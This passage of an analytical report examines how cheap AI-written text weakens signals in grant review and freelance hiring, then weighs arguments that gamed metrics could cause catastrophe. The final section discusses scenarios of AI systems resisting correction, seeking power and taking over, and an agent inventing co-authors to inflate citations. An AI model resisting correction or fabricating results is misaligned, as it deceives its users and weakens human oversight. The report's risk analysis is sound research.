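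NIH says it uses detection technology, but Rees argues that bans can't work because detectors produce "a huge number of false positives". These occur mainly in text that an LLM has polished, and cheats can use a humanizer to evade detection, so a ban does the most harm to honest applicants who need help with their English.

Word counts would be even worse evidence in a misconduct case. In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) counted how often 68 words and phrases that LLMs overuse appeared in 221,425 abstracts of funded grants. After ChatGPT's release, their frequency rose by 52% at NSF, 27% at NIH and 54% at UKRI. It has since dropped well below its peak at NSF and UKRI. Naser's data don't show whether researchers are using LLMs less, newer models use those words less, or people have learned to delete them.

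### Waiting periods

In April 2026 the ERC announced plans to make some rejected applicants wait longer before applying again, for up to three years. Within three days, more than 1,000 researchers signed an open letter opposing the plan, according to Times Higher Education's *More than 1,000 scientists urge ERC to reverse resubmission rule* (2026). The ERC soon withdrew most of the plan and kept the limits for 2027 only for Synergy Grants, which go to small groups.

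With a waiting period, a failed application uses up years of eligibility. That gives applicants a reason to hold back weak proposals, which an LLM can't change. But the letter's signatories argue that a waiting period would also hold back good proposals that need a second try, and push people toward safe ideas. It would be hardest on early-career researchers and people at poorer institutions. If reviewers agree as little as they did in Yusuf's data, many of the applicants made to wait would have been unlucky.

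Under the letter's proposal, applicants would first submit a two-page outline, and only those the panel invites would write a full proposal. This would save reading time and spare most applicants the longer document. However, an LLM can produce an outline faster than a full proposal, so the number of outlines could grow even faster than the number of full proposals has.

### Lotteries

Some researchers already complain that funding has become a lottery. Research POP describes a proposal in which a panel picks the best applications and a random draw decides which of them get funded.

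If a panel has 1,000 applications for 50 grants and can reliably find the best 100 but can't rank them, a random draw gives each of the 100 a 50% chance. The draw saves the hours the panel would have spent arguing over tiny differences and removes any bias toward famous universities from that last step. However, the strongest of the 100 are worse off than they would be if the panel could identify them.

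The size of the group in the draw matters a great deal. If it included all 950 applications that pass an easy threshold, each would have a 5.3% chance, whether it was brilliant or merely passable. Anyone who could submit two passable proposals would nearly double their chances. This lottery would reward submitting many proposals, which LLMs make easier, unless the funder limited how many times a person can enter. The ERC's 2027 rules already set such a limit, normally one proposal per applicant, according to the University of South Bohemia's *The ERC has published the 2027 Work Programme*.

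### Judging people, and sharing out the reviewing

Rees and Wilsdon would rather funders gave less weight to the written proposal and more to the applicants, their teams and their previous research. A record of finished projects is hard to invent quickly. But the easiest parts of a record to compare are publication and citation counts, which people can buy. Judging applicants by their records also favors those who already have one. Rees and Wilsdon themselves warn against concentrating money on past winners. Future Campus' *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape* proposes paying researchers for what they have already delivered, but concedes that this works badly for early-career researchers and risky ideas.

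Preliminary data are also a signal that takes effort to produce, and asking for them can shut out whole subjects. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, imagine a researcher who wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers. No dataset exists, so the researcher would spend the first year building one. A rival who studies an English-language system already has data and early results. A panel could reasonably find the second project more feasible every time, and the lack of existing data would keep the small language unstudied.

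Since October 2026, UKRI has been expanding distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. A pilot cut the time from deadline to decision by between 53% and 65%, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*. Every new applicant is also a new reviewer, so the load per reviewer doesn't grow. But applicants have to take on the reviewing, and they have a reason to mark down their competitors. UKRI also plans to work with universities to hold down the number of applications to popular schemes, which would leave universities to decide whose proposals to send.

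Letting AI reject applications has gone badly so far. In a cybersecurity call that UKRI helped fund, AI rejected half of the applications before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After a backlash, the organizers agreed to reassess all the rejected applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). In Yusuf's study, the best AI model's scores had a correlation of only 0.14 with those of individual panel members, compared with 0.38 between the members themselves. But that study used fairly small open models, and stronger ones may do better. UKRI plans to test AI on old applications first, where a mistake can't cost anyone a grant.

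### AI agents that write whole applications

Most of the data so far come from people who used a chatbot to draft or polish text. In June 2026, Rees warned that agentic models could do the entire job. Such a system could read a researcher's papers, the funder's criteria and earlier winning applications, then come up with an idea, write the proposal and submit it. The researcher might contribute little more than a name. "The marginal cost of producing an application falls to zero," Rees says in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026).

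Rees also expects reviewers to use the same kind of agents. If models trained on past winners write the proposals and similar models score them, funding would go to the proposals that most resemble past winners. Qian and colleagues found that LLM-heavy projects more closely resemble recently funded work, which is a small, early sign of movement in that direction.

The evidence for this forecast is mixed. Wilsdon said in June that early figures for 2026 showed growth speeding up. Applications to the Marie Curie call, which has closed since then, rose 27%, after rising 65% the year before. Applying will also still take some effort. Bart De Strooper, a neuroscientist who wants the ERC to ask for much less, describes about 50 pages of paperwork on ethics, protocols and the institution's support on top of the 10-page proposal. An AI agent can fill in the forms, but a university still has to agree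 to host the project.

UKRI's list of measures also includes interviews for higher-risk awards. An interview is the kind of signal Spence described, because an applicant who has thought about the proposal for years would need little preparation to defend it to a room full of specialists, while one who has barely read it would struggle. But interviews take a lot of the panel's time, so only shortlisted applicants can have one, and someone still has to choose the shortlist from the written applications.

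## Cover letters on a freelance job market

On Freelancer.com, one of the world's largest freelancing websites, many jobs take only a few hours or days, so employers can't spend long choosing someone. An employer posts a short job description, and workers around the world reply with a price (their bid) and a brief cover letter. Economist Anaïs Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers there get around 60 applications within a few minutes.

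Employers also see each applicant's country, ratings and past jobs. A letter that discussed the details of the job used to give them evidence that the worker had read the post and thought about it. Since April 2023, workers on some paid plans have been able to generate such a letter with one click, and employers can't see who did.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used the site's records to estimate what happens when this signal stops working. They studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, from January 2021 to July 2024. The records include the letters, the bids, who got each job, how it went and, for most applicants, the time between opening the job post and applying.

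### How tailored a letter is

Galdin and Silbert had an LLM score each letter 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five are about tailoring, such as whether the worker has read the post and understands how complex the task is. The other four are about general quality, such as grammar and relevant experience. The tailoring questions count double, and the total is rescaled from 0 to 18. A letter gets no points for tailoring if it is more than 96% identical to another letter by the same worker, so even a flawless letter scores at most 5.1 if it is pasted into every application.

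The average letter before ChatGPT scored 5.2. In 2024, letters written with the site's AI tool averaged 11.9.

### What employers paid for tailoring

Before ChatGPT, a cover letter that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as lowering the bid by about $26, when the average bid was $149. When Galdin and Silbert separated questions about tailoring from questions about general quality, they found that employers were willing to pay more for tailoring but not measurably more for general quality.

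Employers had good reason to value tailoring. Workers who spent more time on an application wrote more tailored letters, and the same worker's letters were more tailored when they spent longer on them. Among workers who got the job, each extra point on the tailoring score was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing it with a five-star rating. More than half of applicants spent less than a minute reading the post and writing the letter, so someone who spent even two minutes had spent longer than most.

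By 2024, the value of one standard deviation of tailoring had fallen from $26 to about $15. This drop understates the change, because letters varied more by then, so a standard deviation covered a bigger difference in tailoring. The value of each point on the tailoring scale fell from about $9 to about $3.

Tailoring also no longer predicted whether a worker would finish the job with five stars. The time a worker spent on the application still predicted this almost as well as before, but employers can't see that time, and they could no longer infer it from the letter. Among letters written with the site's tool, those that took longer were less tailored, since drafts submitted within seconds already scored very high on tailoring.

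### A simulated market without letters

These comparisons don't show whether employers ended up with worse workers, and LLMs also changed other things, such as how fast people can code. Galdin and Silbert therefore modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT and removed only the cover letters.

The researchers first estimated how a worker's chance of getting a job depended on the bid and on the time spent on the application. They then assumed that workers chose both to earn as much as they could on average. Under that assumption, a worker who spends eight minutes on a letter when similar workers spend one must find the extra effort easier, which the researchers took as a sign of higher ability. They similarly used the bid to infer the lowest pay the worker would accept. They estimated from employers' choices that a one-standard-deviation increase in ability was worth about $52 to employers.

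In the final run of the market, workers chose only a bid, so employers had to judge ability from other information, such as each worker's reputation and country.

| Outcome | Change when letters become useless |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average winning bid | −5% |
| Share of jobs filled | −1.5% |
| Workers' total gain | −4% |
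| Employers' total gain | up by less than 1% |
| Combined gain | −1% |

Workers' gain is their pay minus both the lowest pay they would have accepted and the cost of writing applications. It falls by 4% even though workers no longer spend any effort on letters.

The most able workers lose partly because they tend to want slightly higher pay. When employers can't recognize ability, price matters more, and cheaper workers get more of the jobs. Able workers who need high pay do worst, with 24% fewer hires. Employers are about as well off as before, because the workers they hire are less able but also paid less. The market as a whole loses very little, and the main effect is to move work from more able workers to less able ones.

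The model's "ability" is not the same as skill at coding. Nobody tested these workers, and someone might also spend longer on a letter because they are keen or have a free afternoon. Still, the link between effort and five-star ratings suggests that the measure captures something employers care about.

The simulation's most important assumption is that letters become completely useless. Employers still paid something for tailoring in 2024, so the simulation may exaggerate the loss. But tailoring had stopped predicting good work by then, so some employers may have been paying extra for a meaningless signal. That could be worse than ignoring the letters, as employers do in the simulation.

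The simulation also assumes employers have no new way to judge applicants, so it probably overstates the loss. On the other hand, it keeps the number of applicants fixed, while the real average rose from 29 per job before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards. Actual winning bids fell from $113 to $108, close to the simulated drop, but faster coding with LLMs could also explain the fall.

### What the tool did for the people who used it

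Using the tool may still make sense for an individual applicant. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the tool's April 2023 launch using 5.5 million applications for PHP programming and internet marketing jobs. Only workers on certain membership plans got access, so the economists could compare how workers with and without access fared before and after the launch. They measured how tailored a letter was by how many distinctive words it shared with the job post.

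Access to the tool made letters more tailored, especially for people who had written generic ones before. It also raised the chance of a callback (the employer starting a private chat) by 0.4 percentage points, from about 7%. Many workers with access rarely used the tool, so the implied gain for an application written with it is larger, about 3.6 points. But the callback gain is only weakly significant, and it faded after two months. The estimate for job offers was too uncertain to show whether access had an effect. The abstract of the paper's November 2026 version no longer mentions a gain in callbacks.

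The evidence that tailoring became a weaker signal is clearer. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% in the latest estimate by Cui and colleagues. In the earlier version of their paper, the link between tailoring and job offers fell by 79%. Yet only about 17% of applications used the tool.

A minority can do this much damage because employers can't tell whose letters to distrust. Suppose 30 of 100 applicants are good workers, and 20 applicants write tailored letters by hand, 16 of them good. A tailored letter then has an 80% chance of coming from a good worker. If 17 of the other 80 applicants use the tool, about three of them will be good. There are now 37 tailored letters, 19 of them from good workers, and the chance is 51%. The 16 good workers who still write their own letters have lost much of the benefit without doing anything differently. (Some applicants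 were probably also using ChatGPT by then, so the site's tool may not deserve all the blame.)

The share of jobs that employers filled didn't change noticeably after the launch, so if the tool helped someone win a job, another applicant would usually have won it otherwise. In Galdin and Silbert's data, applicants as a group spent about 43 minutes on each job before ChatGPT (29 applications averaging 1.5 minutes) and 68 minutes afterwards (63 applications averaging about 1.1 minutes). Each application was quicker to write but less than half as likely to succeed.

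As with polished papers, this can happen without anyone cheating. The site itself offered the tool, and each worker's choice to use it is reasonable, but together those choices make everyone's letters less useful.

### Letters for full-time jobs

Employers hiring for permanent jobs may respond differently, because they read longer letters and care more about motivation. For *Labor market signals* (2026), accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues had 137 students at two Dutch universities write letters for entry-level jobs at four large companies, including Philips and PwC. They let a random subset use ChatGPT and blocked it for the rest. Recruiters from the companies graded the letters without knowing about the experiment.

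The letters from students with ChatGPT got grades about 0.2 standard deviations higher, and the weakest letters improved most. But recruiters weren't clearly more likely to want to interview these students. They cared most about the applicant's motivation and the clarity of the letter, while ChatGPT mainly improved the opening and closing paragraphs. It cut grammatical errors by more than a third but used longer words, which made the letters harder to read.

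With so few students, the experiment could have missed a modest gain in interviews. The students also used GPT-3.5, which is far behind current models. A model that can write a convincing paragraph about motivation might help more people get interviews, but it would also make such paragraphs less informative.

In a second experiment, 401 recruiters rated some of the same letters. They did no better than chance at identifying which letters had been written with ChatGPT's help. When told which ones had, they gave higher ratings to the best letters written without it. Honest labels could therefore restore some of the reward for writing a good letter, but applicants who used ChatGPT have little reason to disclose it.

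Abbas Nejad and colleagues estimate that LLM use makes matching workers to jobs up to 0.8% less efficient. This is close to Galdin and Silbert's estimate of 1%, but their models work so differently that the agreement may be a coincidence.

### Whether other signals can replace the letter

On Freelancer.com, employers have partly switched from cover letters to workers' past records. In Galdin and Silbert's data, a reputation score one standard deviation higher was worth as much to employers as a bid $28 lower before ChatGPT and $46 lower in 2024. Cui and colleagues found that the link between review scores and callbacks grew by about 5% after the site launched its AI cover letter tool, but the link with job offers didn't change.

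A good track record is harder to produce than a good letter, although some people buy reviews. But it gives employers different information. In Galdin and Silbert's model, reputation, country and how quickly a worker found the job post together explain only about 3% of the differences in ability that letters used to reveal. A tailored letter showed whether the worker had understood the job on offer, which ratings from earlier jobs can't show.

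Relying on records could also shut out newcomers. Someone with no ratings could once compete by writing a careful letter, but now has little to offer except a low price. The model estimates that over a quarter of workers are already willing to pay to get a job, almost certainly because a first good rating leads to later work.

Neither study of Freelancer.com shows that established workers have benefited at newcomers' expense, as Cui and colleagues worry they will. In the simulation, the change in workers' hiring rates depended much less on their reputation than on their ability, which suggests that able newcomers lose mainly to less able newcomers. But the simulation assumes that employers value reputation as much as they did before ChatGPT. They now value it more, so the danger to newcomers is probably greater than the simulation suggests.

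Siddiq and Zhang's *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (2026) followed 49,610 workers on Upwork, a similar site, from 2021 to early 2026. It measured how well workers' profiles and prices predicted the number of contracts they got, and compared fields where LLMs can do much of the work, such as translation, with fields where they can't. After ChatGPT's release, the combined importance of skills, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8% in the fields most exposed to LLMs relative to unexposed ones, while the importance of price rose by 1.1%. Credentials and reputation both became less important, though they should have become more important if clients had simply stopped trusting text that workers write about themselves.

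Siddiq and Zhang think clients see workers as more interchangeable because LLMs help weaker workers catch up. If so, clients lose less when they can't identify the best applicant, and losing a signal does less harm than a model based on pre-ChatGPT data would predict. In fields exposed to LLMs, demand also moved toward cheaper workers, most clearly in the last year of the data, which fits this explanation.

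Part of the 7.8% follows automatically from a drop of about 7% in contracts in the most exposed fields. Siddiq and Zhang also had no data on cover letters and used profiles from March 2026 to represent earlier years. Their results and those from Freelancer.com could both be right if employers first turned to reputation and later cared less about differences between workers.

Employers could also rely on recommendations from people they trust. A professor writing in Knowledge at Wharton argues that recommendations will keep their value even if AI helps write them, because recommending a bad candidate damages the recommender's reputation. Relying on recommendations favors applicants who know the right people and doesn't help a programmer who has never had a client.

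Galdin suggests live tests for more valuable jobs, or hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. On a job that pays $110, a trial would cost $11, so an employer could try three unknown workers for $33. The workers might use an LLM for the trial, but they would probably use it for the rest of the job too, so the employer would still see what kind of work to expect.

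## Whether gamed metrics could lead to catastrophe without goal-directed AI

An employer who makes a bad hire on a $110 coding job loses little and can try somebody else next week. Some AI safety researchers think a similar process could do enormous and permanent damage if it spread through companies, governments and the media. In their account, it would be enough for people and institutions to get much better at raising the numbers that others judge them by, even if no AI system rebelled or secretly wanted anything.

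### Getting what we can measure

The best-known version of this argument is the first part of *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019). Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes goals that can be pursued by trial and error from goals that can't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. This method fails if the goal is to help Bob work out whether Alice would be good for society, because there is no quick way to test whether the help was any good.

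Machine learning works by trying huge numbers of options and keeping what scores well, so Christiano expects it to help much more with goals that are easy to measure. Police forces could get very good at reducing reported crime by suppressing complaints, and companies could raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators.

People would notice these problems and for a while fix them by improving the measures and restricting the worst abuses. But as the economy became more complex, fixing them would become too hard for people. AI systems would take over that job too, and also pursue something easy to measure. Christiano doesn't expect a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Most people would be getting richer, and any country that slowed down would fall behind the others. Eventually humans would have little influence over where society was heading.

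The second part of the post is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves, which could lead to a sudden collapse. Only the scenario in the first part seems possible without such systems.

Clarke (2020) points out in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* that the first part of the original scenario doesn't describe human extinction, so it is an existential catastrophe only if humanity gets permanently stuck in it. Clarke gives five reasons why that might happen. Anyone who gives up the AI systems loses to competitors who keep them, and the people who profit from the systems lobby against change. Good official numbers make it unclear whether anything is wrong. Society also forgets how to manage without AI, and the AI systems may eventually resist correction.

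Clarke compares this to the colonization of New Zealand. Each Māori tribe had good reason to trade land for guns and tools, because tribes without guns were devastated in wars with those that had them. But together these trades helped the British gain control of the country. The comparison shows how a group can lose control of its future through individually sensible decisions. It is less helpful for judging whether this can happen without a goal-directed opponent, because the British had goals of their own.

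### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why institutions might stop serving people even if nobody intended it. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions can't function without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labor for over a century.

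If AI did most of the work, companies could grow and governments could fund themselves without most of the population. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Trouble in one institution could also spread to others, for example if companies spent their profits on lobbying. If governments responded by supporting everyone who had lost a job, those people would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

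None of this requires AI systems to scheme. Kulveit and colleagues say it could happen "simply by individuals and institutions following their local incentives". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents and has no single defining event.

But this argument is only partly about metrics. The economy could look healthy by the usual measures while people lost their influence over it, but the main cause is that AI replaces human workers and decision-makers, which is a much bigger change than cheap text. AI systems that could run a company or a government office would have to pursue goals over many steps, so they would be agentic even if they did exactly what their owners asked. The scenario therefore probably requires agentic AI systems, although they don't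 have to seek power.

### Overfitting and the strong version of Goodhart's law

A gamed metric could become useless, leaving people no worse off than if they had never had it. But according to the strong version of Goodhart's law, optimizing a proxy hard enough leaves people further from their real goal than if nobody had optimized at all. The idea comes from a problem in machine learning called overfitting.

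Developers train a model on one set of examples but want it to do well on new ones. At first, it makes fewer errors on both as training continues. With too much training, the model starts to learn quirks of the training examples, and its errors on new examples rise again, sometimes far above where they started.

Suppose ten measurements lie close to a smooth curve. A formula with four adjustable numbers can pass near all of them. One with ten can pass through every point exactly, but it may have to swing wildly between the points and so predict very badly there. Similarly, a school that tries a little harder to raise test scores will probably teach its pupils more, but a school that pursues nothing else may drop everything that isn't on the test.

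The same thing can happen when someone picks the top scorers from a list. Suppose 990 honest applicants have qualities spread evenly between 0 and 10, and each applicant's score equals their quality. Ten others have a quality of 1 but score 15 by gaming the metric.

| Who gets chosen | Average quality |
|---|---|
| 1,000 applicants (everyone) | 5.0 |
| Top 100 by score | 8.7 |
| Top 20 by score | 5.5 |
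| Top 10 by score | 1.0 |

Choosing the top 100 works well, because only a tenth of them are cheats. But choosing the top ten is much worse than choosing at random. If there were 50 cheats instead of ten, even the top 100 would have an average quality of only about 5.4.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes recent mathematical results that explain when this happens. A metric's error is its difference from the real goal, and the results depend on how common extreme errors are compared with extreme quality. If extreme quality is more common, the top scorers are mostly good, and more optimization keeps helping. If extreme errors are more common, most top scores come from error, and more optimization eventually does harm. In between, more optimization just stops helping. Mathematicians have proved this only for certain families of distributions, but the results fit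 the example, where no honest applicant can score above 10 and the cheats all score 15.

The analogy with overfitting is not entirely discouraging, because making a model more powerful sometimes cures the problem. A formula with 10,000 adjustable numbers can pass through all ten data points and still be smooth between them. Developers can also keep some examples out of training, test the model on them regularly and stop when its errors start to rise, but institutions rarely have a similar safeguard.

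There is also much less evidence for the strong version outside machine learning. Teaching to the test, a common example, shows that test scores have become less informative, but not that pupils learn less than they would without tests.

### Five conditions for a catastrophe

These arguments suggest five conditions that gaming would have to meet to be catastrophic. The list is this report's own synthesis.

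1. Institutions use the metric to make weighty decisions.
2. Cheap AI pushes the metric beyond the range it was designed for.
3. The real goal falls below its ungamed level, meaning the level it would have if nobody optimized for the metric at all. It isn't enough for the goal to stop improving.
4. The signals that would reveal the damage have been gamed too.
5. The harm is vast, or people can't reverse it.

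The first two conditions already hold in some places. Universities use citation counts when they hire, and formulaic health papers can end up in the reviews that doctors rely on. So few applications to the EU's Marie Curie fellowships now fail the quality threshold that it hardly filters anything.

The third condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a gamed metric has to leave people worse off than having no metric at all. When cover letters stopped being informative, employers ended up roughly where they would have been without letters. To end up worse off, they would have had to do something like pay extra for a letter that no longer meant anything. The research on vitamin D and depression may be a small example of the condition being met, because someone who trusted the number of papers would be worse off than someone who had read nothing and had no opinion.

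Clarke's example is CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and judge officers. In one year, reported crime in New York was down 80%, but officers said in interviews that the real drop was about 40%. Clarke thinks CompStat may have made cities less safe than they would have been without it, because police ignored some victims and targeted innocent people. But a 40% drop is still a large improvement, and whether CompStat did harm overall depends on how much crime would have fallen without it. Other successful policies started around the same time, so they may account for some of the drop.

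Predictive policing shows how the fourth condition could arise. As Manheim describes it, a system predicts more crime in areas with many minority residents, so more police go there and find more crime. The new figures then seem to confirm the prediction, so people can no longer use the data to find the mistake, even if nobody has falsified anything.

In each of the cases of gaming with cheap AI text, researchers still had some independent evidence to use, such as the time freelancers spent on their applications or the Facebook groups where sellers asked for fake reviews. None of these cases comes close to meeting the fifth condition. The most serious harm is probably that false safety warnings could lead patients to stop taking drugs they need, but doctors and regulators can correct these warnings.

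### The harm so far is mostly waste and unfairness

A skeptic could say that these harms are very far from a catastrophe. In the simulated freelance market, making cover letters useless reduced the combined gain of workers and employers by about 1%. Reviewers waste time on bad papers, and honest sellers and applicants lose out to cheats. Clarke uses the pressure on academics to publish as an example of a metric that does some harm but may still be better than the alternatives.

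Christiano's story also begins with problems that people can handle, so it predicts mild harm for now. But mild harm is just as expected if gaming always remains a nuisance, so it doesn't favor either view.

The two views make different predictions about repairs. If Christiano is right, each fix should work less well than the one before, and more of the checking should pass to automated systems that people can't check. There are signs of the second change in peer review, where reviewers used LLMs for more than half of the reviews at one large conference in 2026. But those reviewers were saving themselves effort, not handing over papers that had become too hard for people to judge. There is very little evidence either way on whether fixes now stop working sooner than earlier ones did.

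### Gaming is old

Paper mills, fake reviews and bulk citations all existed before ChatGPT, and universities and shops survived them. AI may have changed only their volume.

The amount of gaming can matter a great deal, however. A filter that works against a little gaming can fail against a lot. Manheim also points out that many parties together can change how a system behaves without any of them expecting it.

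Clarke gives a historical example of gradual change that people couldn't reverse. Farming could support more people than hunting and gathering, so farming communities grew and displaced hunter-gatherers. Yet farming arguably made the average person's life worse for thousands of years. After a few generations the farmers couldn't go back, because hunting and gathering would no longer have fed them all. Researchers disagree about some of the health evidence, but the example shows how competition can spread a way of life whether or not it is good for people.

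No one depends on citation counts in this way. A university that stopped using them might choose slightly worse or slightly better professors, but it would survive. The objection is therefore fairly strong for the metrics that people game with cheap AI-generated text today. It would be weaker for a metric that a whole economy is organized around, such as profit.

### People are doing the optimizing

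In every case so far, people gamed the metrics to serve their own goals, such as advertising money for a content farm's owner or a permanent job for a postdoc. The cases therefore show that the optimizer can be outside the AI model, but not that a catastrophe could happen without any optimizer.

This is less damaging to the argument than it might seem, because Christiano and Kulveit et al. both describe scenarios in which companies want profits and politicians want votes. They say that these scenarios don't require an AI system with goals that nobody gave it, at least in the early stages.

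But the risk depends a lot on who or what is optimizing the metric. People respond to fines and bans, and most want something limited. A researcher who buys citations to get tenure has less reason to buy them afterwards. However, an applicant who needs more citations than a rival may keep buying them for as long as the rival does.

Gaming by people also tends to limit itself, since a metric that nobody trusts isn't worth gaming. If universities stopped believing citation counts, nobody would pay $300 for 50 citations. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar limit on harmful ideologies. An ideology that badly damages its community tends to disappear with that community, because it needs people to spread it. They worry that AI systems could remove this limit by sustaining such ideologies without human believers.

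The equivalent for gamed metrics would be some AI systems producing the signals and others acting on them. An automated buyer could keep rewarding a meaningless number long after people had stopped trusting it. Researchers who fear that AI will both write and review grant applications have a similar worry. But the limit should hold as long as people eventually check what they got for their money.

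### Replacing the metric

People can also stop using a metric that has failed. Employers on Freelancer.com now give more weight to past ratings, and some journals refuse whole categories of formulaic papers.

Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a broader version of this objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*. Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios such as the one by Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that makes problems worse but leave out the feedback that would slow them down. These scenarios describe a society that slides toward disaster "without meaningful opposition", although history suggests that people would organize, argue and fight back. People also react to what they expect to happen. A bank can fail because its customers think it will, and fear of AI could likewise change events long before AI does.

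Recent events give this some support. After researchers protested, the European Research Council withdrew most of its plan to make rejected applicants wait before reapplying. But the plan was meant to prevent too many applications, so opposition doesn't always help to repair a metric.

People can also game the metrics that replace gamed ones, and metrics that are hard to game, such as endorsements, often favor insiders. Even if every gamed metric were replaced, newcomers could end up with much less chance of succeeding. That would be a serious loss, but a different one from the catastrophe Christiano describes.

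Jedlička's summary of the scenario from Kulveit and colleagues rather underplays their discussion of resistance. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence the governments and public opinion that might otherwise restrain them, and they cite the tobacco industry as a past example. But the tobacco industry eventually lost many of its fights, so the example supports both sides. The disagreement is mainly about whether opposition would still have any power once the economy no longer needed most people's work, and there is no historical evidence to settle it because such an economy has never existed.

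### Dantzig's diet

In *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, forum user grue_slinky raises three objections to Christiano's argument but does not claim that any of them is decisive.

The first argument is from precedent. In grue_slinky's view, people usually try a new tool on everything, quickly notice where it gives silly results and stop using it there. For example, in the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to find the best solution to a certain kind of problem. He later used it to plan a diet and promised to eat whatever the computer recommended. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts, Dantzig gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

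Dantzig had two advantages that many victims of gaming lack: the mistake was obvious before he ate anything, and he was choosing a diet for himself. A shopper can't easily see that a rating is fake, and a cheat who wins a grant doesn't suffer the loss of the research that went unfunded. So the precedent is reassuring about people who misuse a tool on themselves, but much less so about people who use one against others.

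The second objection is that there was no particular evidence of Christiano's scenario by the end of the 2010s, although machine learning was already widespread. There is more evidence now, because AI has helped people raise measurable signs of quality without raising quality itself, which is how the scenario is supposed to begin. But AI made these signs easier to fake mostly by reducing the time and money needed to produce text, whereas Christiano describes a search for strategies that nobody had thought of. The new evidence therefore supports the general worry more than it supports that mechanism.

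The third objection is that there is no particular reason to focus on how easy goals are to measure. Machine learning in 2019 also did badly where data were scarce or where a task required an understanding of cause and effect, and one could invent a disaster story about each weakness. One reply is that most of those weaknesses are temporary, but AI will still need some way to tell success from failure. Mathematics offers some support for this, since software can check a proof but not whether the theorem matters.

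AI can also pursue goals that have no simple score, because people can judge results directly and AI systems can learn from those judgments. This helps as long as the judges can tell good work from work that only looks good, so it still depends on how well people can judge things they can't inspect closely.

### Hard optimization may bring agents back in

Some of Christiano's readers doubt that the story could get very bad without goal-directed AI. In a comment under Clarke's post, Donald Hobson argues that almost any simple goal leads to a terrible outcome if a system pursues it hard enough. An AI system told to reduce crime might start by improving schools and cleaning up lead pollution, but no sharp line separates those measures from rewiring people's brains so they always obey the law. A system that could do that would be a powerful agent, and it could destroy humanity as a side effect.

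Vanessa Kosoy adds that companies and governments have strong reasons to build AI systems that can plan long-term, because such planning is very useful in business, politics and war. Even if a world of narrow tools would be safer, whoever built a capable planner first would gain an advantage.

Christiano largely agrees that the story would come to involve goal-directed AI. In the comments under his post, he tells Carl Shulman that an AI takeover would follow fairly soon, perhaps within about a year, and that the first part of the post is misleading about this. He wrote it that way to describe the last period in which people could still have changed course. Shulman then argues that halfway situations are unstable. If people had reasonably trustworthy AI, they would use it to build better AI and undo the damage, and if they had lost the power to undo it, they would soon lose almost everything.

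In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano says the changes would become permanent because, once people have made some collective system much more powerful than themselves, it could stop them from rolling the changes back. Christiano has also written that catastrophic versions of "you get what you measure" are a kind of power-seeking by misaligned AI, and that power-seeking is the main way the problem would become permanent.

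The person who made the best-known argument for catastrophe through easily measured goals doesn't think that metrics alone would cause one. Bad metrics could still do great harm early on by weakening the institutions that would otherwise notice and respond to a dangerous AI system. Gaming would then contribute to a catastrophe without being its complete cause, which is a more modest and more plausible claim.

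### Whether the gaming still happens without agentic models

Most of the data on gaming come from people who asked a chatbot for text or clicked a button on a website. Freelancer.com's letter-writing tool, for example, dates from April 2023. No agentic model was involved during that period.

Automation now covers much more than writing sentences. In June 2026 Geraint Rees warned about agents that handle whole grant applications, and that September the researchers He and Govindan built their 67 machine-written test sites with an ordinary website builder. These examples don't show how much of today's gaming involves agentic models, and none of the studies of the seven cases measured it. The finished text often looks the same whether a person pasted it from a chatbot or an agent posted it.

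Even if agents did all the gaming, they would be pursuing their users' goals, so these cases would still involve no AI system with a goal of its own. As a description of these cases, "without any agentic model" is becoming outdated faster than "without an AI system that wants something".

Agents could still make the problem worse, because they could do the trial and error that Christiano describes. In the experiment with 2,000 AI-written articles, the pages sank in Google's rankings and the company left them alone. An agent could have tracked which pages kept their rankings, rewritten the rest, looked for links and tried again every day. It might also find methods its user never thought of. Someone who told an agent to raise their citation count might not know that it had invented six co-authors, which would make it harder to decide whom to punish.

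### What mild cases can show about stronger optimization

Existing cases are useful evidence about how gaming starts, whom it harms and how long institutions take to respond, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if metrics were optimized far harder. In the example with 1,000 applicants, an employer who hires the top 100 sees good results and can't tell from them that hiring only the top ten would be a disaster. Maier and colleagues argue that the point where results turn bad can't be found in advance, because finding it would require an exact description of what people really want. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on how hard they optimize.

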